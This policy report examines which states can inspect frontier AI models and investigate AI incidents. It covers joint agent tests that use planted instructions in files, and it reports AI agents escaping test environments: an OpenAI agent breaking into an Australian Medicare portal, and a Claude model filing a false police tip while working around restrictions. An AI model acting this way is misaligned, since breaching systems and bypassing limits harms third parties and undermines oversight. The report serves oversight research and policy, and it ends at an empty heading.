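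Inspectors can learn things from a company's records that they cannot learn by testing its models. In November 2026, for example, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and how they had changed their security practices since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Governments can inspect open-weight models without permission, because developers publish the weights for anyone to download and test. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A small state with a few engineers and enough computing power could therefore study models that are only months behind the frontier, at least at hacking. It would still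 learn nothing about the newest closed models or what happens inside the companies.

### The institutes compared

Ten governments cooperate on testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the UK government, they founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator. The table covers the network's members, then China and India. As before, "not established" means the question is open. The last column mostly describes the network's third joint test, whose results came out in July 2025.

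| | Money and staff | Power over models | Published testing work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Not established | Not established | Ran hacking tests and checked English results |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | Cannot give companies orders | Translated tasks, marked results, analysed hacking transcripts |
| EU | 145 staff in the AI Office, 38 of them on AI safety | Legal power to demand documents and model access, order changes and impose fines | Ran hacking tests and analysed transcripts |
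| France | Not established | Not established | Supplied tasks and tools, ran extra tests |
| Japan | Not established | Not established, but the 2025 AI law has no penalties | Translated tasks, checked English results |
| Kenya | Not established | Not established | Wrote ten fraud tasks, translated, marked results, analysed transcripts |
| Singapore | Not established | Not established | Led the fraud and data-leak tests and ran them |
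| South Korea | Not established | Not established | Ran extra tests, translated, analysed transcripts |
| United Kingdom | Not established | None, access depends on goodwill | Led the hacking tests, compared open and closed models |
| United States | Not established | Testing agreements with five developers | Not listed among participants in the joint test |
| China | Not established | Legal power over services offered to the public | Not established |
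| India | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The many gaps are a limited finding, because some of the missing figures are probably in budget documents. But those figures are much harder to find than information on which institutes belong to the network.

China matters most among the non-members because it is a host state. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, allow regulators to inspect companies that offer generative AI to the public. The companies must cooperate and explain their training data and algorithms. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. However, the measures don't apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China, so an inspector could not use them to examine an unreleased model. It is also unclear how well Chinese regulators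 can test for dangerous abilities.

India announced its AI safety institute in January 2025 and designed it as a hub that works with universities and other research partners. This is an inexpensive way to find skilled staff, but a university has no power to require a company to hand over a model.

### A joint test of AI agents

Network members have tested models together at least three times. The third exercise is the best documented and, according to the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, the largest. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on hacking.

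*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the first strand worked. The organisers assembled 158 tasks in English, half on fraud and half on leaks, and members translated them into eight other languages. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests with a trap. The agent might have to open a file that contained an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, or post a batch of tweets, one of which included a password. The agents used simulated tools, so no real money or passwords were at risk.

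Two models acted as agents, a larger closed one and a smaller open-weight one. Two other models judged their behaviour, and people who knew each language then marked the same results. The organisers used two main measures:

pass rate = tasks that people marked as a pass ÷ all tasks

discrepancy rate = tasks on which a person and a judging model disagreed ÷ tasks that a person could mark as pass or fail

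The agents passed about 40 percent of the tasks in English. This was only slightly better than in other languages overall, and they did worse in English on some kinds of task. The best result in any language was about 57 percent for one model and 35 percent for the other. In an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, the highest pass rates were around 99 percent. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the switch from conversations to agent tasks may explain only part of the drop.

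Agents could fail a task without doing anything dangerous, either by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by being unable to use the tools. The 60 percent fail rate on the English tasks therefore does not measure how often they did something dangerous.

The judging models disagreed with people on about 23 and 28 percent of tasks, and in most languages they were too lenient. On these results, governments that hope to make up for a lack of staff by letting AI do the marking would still need people who speak the language.

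In the hacking strand, teams from the UK, Australia and the EU tested two open-weight models on tasks from two public collections, giving each model ten attempts at every task, and then varied the settings. Doubling the amount of text a model could use per attempt produced almost no extra successes. The models also ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. These faults may have caused some of the failures, so an inspector who missed them could declare a capable model harmless.

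Smaller members did useful work without much computing power because Singapore ran the main tests in its strand. Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks and their simulated tools, helped with translation and marking, and had its analysts read transcripts from the hacking tests. Kiswahili was one of the nine languages, and even a rich institute would struggle to do that part without Kiswahili speakers.

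The exercise was closer to training for inspection than to an actual inspection. The organisers wanted to improve their methods. They did not name the models, and no developer had to fix anything.

### Are any of the institutes mostly form?

Evidence that an institute works would be a developer correcting a fault that the institute found, or a government relying on the institute's tests to make a decision.

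The UK's institute comes closest to being able to inspect advanced AI models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models in tests before release. The paper relies on the annual report of the government department that the institute belongs to, so the department is partly assessing itself. But other countries' institutes also use the UK institute's testing software, Inspect, which suggests that it works.

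Kenya's case is less clear. It wrote tasks and marked results for the joint test, and that work is hard to dismiss as a façade. But helping with someone else's test does not show that Kenya could examine a model for its own government. The Australian Department of Industry (2025) also did not list Kenya among the members that met in Vancouver when the results came out. If Kenya was absent, the reason may only be a small travel budget, though a small budget would itself be a problem.

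Australia, by contrast, performed some of the functions of an AI safety institute before it had one. Four organisations did the technical work: a national science agency's data unit, a university institute, a non-profit research group and a security company. The government announced the institute only in November 2025, four months after the results appeared.

The United States has far more technical expertise than Kenya but does not appear among the participants in the third test. Its institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the standards agency NIST. NIST (2026) described the institute's role in the network as advocating both "U.S. interests" and sound measurement. The institute's absence from one exercise is weak evidence about its domestic work, which includes testing models under agreements with their developers.

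The network could also become a formality with little practical effect. Since the third test, it has published principles, open questions and a first guide to best practice, which cover practical matters such as how to compare results and find bugs in a test. In the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed that evaluators should explain what a test is for and allow others to repeat it, but they had not settled how to test a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it. The network still needs to show that its members' tests lead to safer models.

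### What the EU can demand

The EU has the clearest legal powers in the network. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists powers to request documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines. The highest fine is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. (The higher maximum of 7 percent is for banned uses of AI.)

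These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) points out that a company can also be fined just for refusing a request for information. The EU hosts few frontier developers, so most of its influence comes from the size of its market. A small country could pass the same law, but a developer might leave that country rather than comply.

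The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative.

The first hard case followed two incidents in the summer, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The office's requests to developers cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

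In September a Commission spokesman said that the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies, according to a spokesperson (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations might open in December or January.

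Letters are a recorded use of legal power, which most governments in this field cannot show. But they count as inspection only if someone checks the answers. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three advocacy groups also complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

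The AI Act may also not cover models that are still being tested. It exempts research, and because both incidents happened during testing, some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the lawyers are right, the EU can inspect a model once it is on the market but not when it most needs to, during the months when the developer is finding out what the model can do. The Chinese measures have a similar gap.

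The AI Office is also short of people. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said in July 2026 that the office had 145 staff, including 34 on the compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Even if they all went to these two teams, the teams would have 110 people. The advocacy group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

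Meanwhile, the AI Office's workload is growing. A law that took effect on 27 July gave it sole responsibility for AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). That would include many popular chatbots. There is some risk that the office is being relied on before it has enough capacity, but it has help from a panel of 60 independent scientists and a secure channel for whistleblowers, both described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office can also concentrate on the handful of companies with the most capable models.

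### Permission in the UK and the US

The UK has the reverse problem. Its institute has experienced testers but no legal power to make a company share a model. Developers have voluntarily let it test models before release, but in September 2026 it became clear that others also had a say in that decision.

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior American official described this as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

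The US government reversed its position in October (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. During that time the institute could presumably still use the released models like any customer, but it had lost the deeper access that makes its work valuable. Even with a developer's agreement, access depends on the host state's continued consent.

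On 13 October, soon after the access returned, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) mentions shared information on frontier models, coordinated evaluations and possible staff exchanges. The partnership could help both countries make better use of their experts, but it would not have protected either from the White House's request.

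American testing is also formally voluntary. The US institute has agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary process for developers to share models 30 days before wider release. The order ruled out turning this process into a licensing system, as *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* explains.

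But the US government can influence AI companies in other ways. That same month it placed an export control order on Anthropic, which then withdrew its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model to a small number of approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports that officials were worried about the models' hacking abilities. A company is likely to treat such a request as almost an order when a competitor has just withdrawn its best products.

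This gives the United States more practical power over frontier models than any other country except perhaps China, although it has no general law on inspecting them. But outsiders can't easily tell what the rules are. In August the government was finalising a review process for closed models only, and it was unclear whether officials would publish the details, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). A process that depends on requests can also change as quickly as the British institute's access did.

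### Private evaluators have gone further inside

Private organisations now have the deepest known access to American developers. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic compares these staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

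OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

A person with an employee's access can look up things that the AI Office has to request by letter, and can notice things the office would not have known to ask about. Unlike METR, however, bank examiners work for the government. A bank can't make them leave, and their findings can lead to penalties. METR first got access because the company chose to grant it, and it can publish a damning report but can't stop a release.

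Auditors are due at more companies soon. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), they agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against.

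These arrangements could still help governments that lack their own engineers. The AI Act, for example, allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. There are few such experts, though, and a government would have to check whether they also depend on the developer for access or income.

### Trade rules on source code

A government that passes an inspection law may already have promised not to use part of it, because several trade agreements restrict demands for source code, the instructions that programmers write. Negotiators wanted to stop governments from making companies hand over trade secrets as a condition of selling their products.

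The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) has such a clause. Five of the network's ten members belong to the agreement: Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and the UK. CPTPP members may not require access to the source code of another member's software as a condition for its import, sale or use. The clause covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. The United States is not a CPTPP member, so the clause does not protect code that American companies own.

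The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada protects source code, including algorithms expressed in it, and has no exception for critical infrastructure. But it allows a regulator to demand code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks. A regulator that already suspects a particular company should therefore be able to see its code. Inspectors use routine checks to find problems that nobody yet suspects, but it is less certain that checking every new model before release would count as specific.

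The clauses would not stop most of the tests described above. Inspectors can query a model through an interface without its source code. It is less clear whether the clauses cover weights, since a lawyer could argue that weights are not source code because they are produced by training rather than written by a programmer. The clauses would mainly hinder inspection of the code that a developer uses to train, filter and monitor its models.

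The EU belongs to neither agreement, and the AI Act expressly allows the Commission to ask for source code when it evaluates a model. Canada is less free to demand code. If its parliament required American developers to open their code for inspection before every release, the developers could argue that the law broke the trade agreement. Canadian inspectors might then have to ask for permission, as the British do.

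## Which states can detect and investigate AI incidents

Inspectors try to find out what a model could do. After an AI incident, investigators have to establish what a system actually did, why, and how to stop it from happening again. The evidence they need is often in different hands at each stage:

| Stage | What investigators need | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Signs that an AI system did harm or exceeded its authority | The developer, the organisation affected or the people harmed |
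| Notice to the state | A report that reaches an official who can act | Whoever noticed the incident |
| Preservation of records | The system's transcript, the exact model version and the logs of any computer it reached | The developer and the organisation affected |
| Finding the cause | The instructions, training and safeguards behind the behaviour | Almost always the developer alone |
| Remedy | Proof that the fix works | The developer, though outsiders can test a public product |

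### Two incidents that the authorities missed

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

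The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then got the Medicare server to run its commands without a password, and read parts of the server's internal files and settings. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, has a 24-hour security centre, but nothing in the published timeline suggests that it noticed the intrusion. OpenAI missed it at the time. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". More cases emerged as the company kept looking. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions a notice about a sixth Australian government site.

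The second incident was less serious. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Until then they had no reason to look for the tip, which they found in the site's records, marked as spam.

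Both authorities have far more resources than most of their counterparts elsewhere, yet both depended on the developer to tell them what had happened. Authorities also depend on developers to confirm that an incident hasn't happened. Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. Australian agencies can search their own servers for signs of an intrusion, but they can't check Anthropic's transcripts.

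### How the news reached Canberra

The Australian government heard about the Medicare breach in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Cybersecurity staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
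| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute know | 92 |

OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 am to an address the public uses to report security flaws. Staff found it during a daily check the following afternoon. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company later acknowledged it should have notified the government promptly.

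OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the government caused the last nine days, a delay that would be easy to shorten. A government needs a published contact for AI incidents, someone on duty to read the messages, and a rule about whom to call next. A small state could do this better than Australia did, but it could not make OpenAI write sooner without a law that OpenAI took seriously.

### Who has to report, and to whom

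A few jurisdictions already require AI developers to report incidents:

| Law | Who reports | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that provide the systems | The authority in the member state where the incident happened | Usually 15 days, less for the gravest cases |
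| California's Senate Bill 53 | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | Large frontier developers | An office within the state's financial regulator | 72 hours |

Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary EU code of practice, which adds firmer deadlines for reporting incidents. These deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other kinds of serious harm. The duties for high-risk systems will have little effect until December 2027, when the EU's postponed rules for those systems begin to apply.

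None of these laws would have reliably informed the Australian government. California's covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. A break-in at a statistics portal that injured nobody probably falls outside it. The incident might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's code, but OpenAI would then have reported it to the EU. The breach also happened during internal training and testing, which the AI Act may not cover.

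Incident reports about frontier models go mainly to places that host developers or have a large market. If an incident happens in a country with neither, its government may learn of it only if the company chooses to report it.

On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the rules would also include independent checks of frontier models.

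So far this is a promise, with legislation due in 2027. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it commissioned after the breach, but the one on reporting commits it only to "consider" a mandatory duty with deadlines. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule and no start date.

The hardest detail to settle will be the threshold for reporting, one of the subjects listed in the review's official brief, PM&C's *Terms of Reference*. If Australia required reports only when someone was hurt, as California mostly does, it would not hear about another breach like the Medicare one. But a small regulator would be overwhelmed if it received a report every time an agent did something odd. The review also suggests protecting companies that disclose incidents and near misses, according to Bot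 Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). This could bring in more reports, since companies that fear prosecution have a reason to keep quiet, but it might also make companies harder to punish.

### Why incident databases undercount some countries

Where nobody has to report, researchers often rely on public databases. The best known is the AI Incident Database, whose editors work largely from press reports. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor searches the news automatically. An incident has to pass through several filters before it reaches a database of this kind:

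recorded incidents = actual incidents × share that someone notices × share of those that the press covers × share of those that the database finds

Suppose two countries each have 100 incidents in a year. In the first, people notice 40 percent of them, journalists cover half of those, and the database captures 80 percent of the coverage, so it records 16 incidents. In the second, the shares are 10, 20 and 25 percent, perhaps because few reporters cover technology and most of them write in a language the database handles badly. The database would then record an average of 0.5 incidents a year, so in many years it would record none. These percentages are invented, but because the shares multiply, moderate disadvantages at each step can produce a very large gap.

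A government that accepted the zero as accurate could conclude that it had no problem, and a donor might send its AI safety money elsewhere. Even in countries with plenty of journalists, the press can miss incidents inside companies. No newspaper could have reported the Medicare breach or the Philadelphia tip until someone disclosed them, so an August count of incidents from June and July 2026 would have left out both.

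Countries where the press reports few AI incidents can still improve their own figures. Hospitals, consumer bodies and data protection authorities already receive complaints, and the government could ask them to record when an AI system was involved. People could complain in their own language. These complaints could reveal a lender's software that wrongly rejects applicants or a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but they would not uncover an intrusion by a foreign company's AI agent.

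### Records and causes

The evidence of the Medicare breach was split between Services Australia, which had its server's logs, and OpenAI, which had the transcript of what the agent had tried to do. A state can preserve server logs by itself if its agencies keep them long enough. An agency that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had none left from June by the time OpenAI's email arrived.

A state needs a law to ensure that developers preserve their records. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires companies to keep automatic logs for at least six months. After a serious incident, companies must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect the investigation into its causes. Neither rule was written for AI agents that developers use internally for research.

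Investigators also need to answer two questions about the cause. One is how the agent got in, and Services Australia could work on that itself. It confirmed the flaw five days after OpenAI's email, with help from penetration testers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. Many governments have a cybersecurity team that could do the same, or could hire one.

Investigators also need to establish why an agent with an ordinary research task broke into a government server. The answer depends on the agent's instructions, training and missing safeguards, and OpenAI holds the evidence about all three. The company offered Services Australia a briefing and "supporting evidence", which was useful, but OpenAI decided what to offer.

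Anthropic published its own explanation of the Philadelphia tip and similar cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. This describes the behaviour well but does not explain why training produced it. The paper also omits the names of the affected organisations and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These reasons are sensible, but the omissions make the account harder for outside researchers to check.

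Australia intends its AI Safety Institute to assess models independently. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants the government to set capability requirements for the people who test models and investigate serious incidents. Its chief executive asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" If it is unclear whether Australia will have these people, most other countries are unlikely to be able to investigate the cause of a serious incident without the developer's help.

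### When a state can stop the harm itself

A state can sometimes stop harm before it understands the cause. The Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026 without needing xAI's logs, because the sexual images officials objected to were appearing in public. The block lasted five days, until xAI had added safeguards.

However, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok a few days before the Philippines acted, and European regulators were also putting pressure on xAI. The company might have ignored a single country acting alone. A block also does little for people whose images are already circulating.

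Kenya was able to suspend Worldcoin in 2023 because the project needed staff and scanning devices in the country. People queued in Nairobi to have their irises scanned. In May, the data protection office told the company behind the project to stop collecting data, but the scanning continued until the government suspended the project in August. In 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the biometric data deleted. Officials did not have to understand how the project's software worked to establish that it was collecting people's data without proper consent.

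Blocking or suspending the Medicare agent would have been useless, because OpenAI was not offering it to Australians. Services Australia could repair the portal, and started doing so before it had finished confirming the flaw, but only OpenAI could change the agent.

### When a company can walk away

Fines are a harder test of a state's power over foreign technology companies, because the company has to pay. Nigeria's consumer protection commission fined Meta US$220 million in July 2024 over its handling of Nigerians' data, mainly on WhatsApp, after a 38-month investigation. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. The case was about privacy rather than AI, but an AI regulator would face the same enforcement problem.

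Meta said in court documents that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria to avoid enforcement. The fine was only about half a day of the company's worldwide revenue in 2024, so Meta was probably more worried about the accompanying orders, which would have changed how it used data. The services stayed online, and the threat may have been a bargaining tactic. But a country of two million people would have much less reason to assume that Meta was bluffing than Nigeria, which has more than 200 million.

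Italy has had less success with Clearview AI, the American facial recognition company. In 2022 its data protection authority fined Clearview €20 million for collecting images of people in Italy from the internet, and ordered it to delete them. The fine remains unenforced. Clearview had no office in the EU and offered no service there that Italy could block. Authorities in France, Greece and the Netherlands have also fined the company and have had similar difficulty collecting the money.

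A state's leverage over an AI company depends heavily on what the company has to lose there, such as users, staff, property or a large contract. Kenya had more power over Worldcoin than Italy had over Clearview, although Italy is much richer and has a stronger privacy law. Worldcoin had to be in Kenya to do what the government objected to, while Clearview could collect photos of Italians' faces from the United States.

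Criminal law could add some leverage. Australia is considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. Executives might fear prosecution more than a fine, but Australia would still need the company's records to prove what it had failed to do. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach, according to a Guardian report cited by Bot Mutiny.

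### What a small state can do alone

The cases suggest the following division of work for a small state that hosts no frontier developer:

| Stage | Technical skill | Legal leverage | What it can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Little for visible harm, a lot for intrusions | Needed to make a developer search its records | Collect complaints and monitor its own systems |
| Notice | Little | Needed to make a foreign developer report | Run a contact point and pass reports on quickly |
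| Preservation | Some | Needed for the developer's records | Keep its own logs |
| Cause | A lot | Needed for transcripts and training records | Find the weakness in its own system |
| Remedy | Little to block a service, a lot to verify a fix to a model | Depends on what the company has to lose in the country | Repair its own systems, block a public product or stop local operations |

A small state can therefore do most of the detection and investigation itself when a public product causes visible harm, often under laws it already has. It can do much less when the system is an agent that a developer runs internally in a distant country. A few newly hired engineers would help the state protect its own servers, but they could not explain the agent's behaviour without the developer's transcripts.

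The cheapest improvements for such a state are a contact point that someone monitors, logs kept for at least six months, and a clear decision about which agency can block a service. All three would have helped in the cases above, and none requires a new AI law. The state would usually need help from a government that the developer has to take seriously to obtain the developer's records.

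## Whether weak national capacity undermines global oversight

Most governments could not establish on their own why a foreign company's AI agent had broken into one of their servers. That is bad for their citizens, but it doesn't necessarily weaken oversight in the rest of the world. There are three main views on whether it does:

- **Concentration:** A few states host the companies that build frontier models, so empty strategies elsewhere hardly matter. Few people put it so bluntly. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, come close when they call it reasonable to hold leading developers and states responsible for AI safety. They worry that treating safety as everyone's job could make these few less accountable.
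- **Spillover:** AI models are used everywhere, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) makes the case for international cooperation partly on the ground that borders cannot contain the harm. On this view, a country without working oversight can become a blind spot, where nobody notices harm, or a haven from other countries' rules.
- **False assurance:** Oversight that exists only on paper can be worse than none. Chowdhury and Das argue that it misleads citizens and investors, and Pritchett and colleagues' work on premature load bearing suggests that it also wastes the few capable officials a country has.

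### Where frontier AI is built

The evidence that AI computing power is concentrated is strong. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Ownership is even more concentrated. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's total. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips.

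The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Stanford HAI reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A data dashboard by Dror Poleg, which covers only a selection of notable models, shows that models from the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models.

Few other governments are trying to catch up. A Chatham House paper on AI sovereignty concludes that only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier, while countries such as France concentrate on a few fields.

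But by Epoch AI's figures, about 18 percent of computing power is outside the United States and China, which is more than China has. It is spread over many countries, and American companies own much of it. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper by Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), puts the combined American and Chinese share higher, at over 90 percent, and counts only 32 countries with data centres built for AI.

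The list of host states could grow. The United Arab Emirates will have a one-gigawatt data centre cluster in Abu Dhabi, the first in OpenAI's Stargate programme outside the United States. The Emirates would become a host state if a company trained a frontier model there. Digital Action found weak safeguards across the Arab countries it studied. The United States would keep some control, because the Emirates accepted American export controls and limits on working with China in return for access to American computing power.

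### Which tasks need every state

A public good is something that nobody can be kept from enjoying, and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. A stable climate is an example. Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that this is only one possibility. If X is the amount available to everyone and x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of n states, there are three simple rules:

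sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

weakest link: X = the smallest contribution

best shot: X = the largest contribution

The economist Scott Barrett applied similar categories to countries in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), which Jonathan Anomaly (2009) summarises in a review. Asteroid defence depends on the best shot, because one country could build a system that saves everyone. Eradicating polio requires every country to succeed, because one failure can undo the others' work. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions add up across countries, so it hardly matters whether a country as small as Monaco takes part.

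Blomquist and colleagues apply the same three categories to AI safety. A breakthrough in proving that software behaves as intended would be a best shot, while shared safety standards need broad participation. They treat basic safety monitoring as a weakest-link task wherever companies develop or use AI. Treating development and use alike seems too broad, because careless training of a frontier model could endanger people everywhere, while a hospital that misuses diagnostic software mainly endangers its own patients.

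The main oversight tasks can be sorted more narrowly:

| Task | Closest type | Which states must be able to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model for dangerous abilities | Best shot | One, if it has access and shares the results |
| Testing a model in local languages | Sum | Each state adds some coverage |
| Controlling how companies train frontier models | Weakest link | Every host state |
| Detecting a fault that causes incidents in many countries | Best shot | Any affected state, if it warns the others |
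| Detecting harm in one country | Local | That country |
| Getting a developer to correct a closed model | Best shot | One state that the developer has to take seriously |
| Stopping misuse of an open-weight model | Between sum and weakest link | Every state where people could misuse it |

The concentration view is right about the control of training, but control won't necessarily be easy, because any one host state can undermine it. Regulators in Nairobi can't make up for a lack of regulators in Washington or Beijing. Blomquist and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each power would be better off if all of them invested in safety, but each fears that its rivals will spend the money on more capable systems instead.

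Hirshleifer also compared how much people neglect each type of public good when contributions are voluntary. They neglect weakest-link goods less than goods that depend on the sum of everyone's contributions, because anyone who contributes too little also loses the benefit. They neglect best-shot goods more, because everyone can wait for somebody else to act.

This suggests that testing AI models needs more attention, even though it demands little of most countries. The members of the international testing network could all leave the hardest work to the British institute, and they would then depend on its access to models. Barrett's theory gives more reason for hope in such cases, since a country may do the work alone if its own benefit exceeds the cost. Even then, it might not share everything it learns. Blomquist and colleagues note that safety research can also make AI systems more capable,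 which gives rival states a reason to keep it secret.

Hirshleifer's result concerns governments' willingness to contribute, not their ability. A government with no engineers cannot contribute more, however much it would benefit from doing so. Other countries then have a selfish reason to help it, which is why Anomaly considers weakest-link goods arguably the most interesting kind of public good. But such help would matter for controlling frontier AI training only in states that host it or might soon.

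### An example with invented numbers

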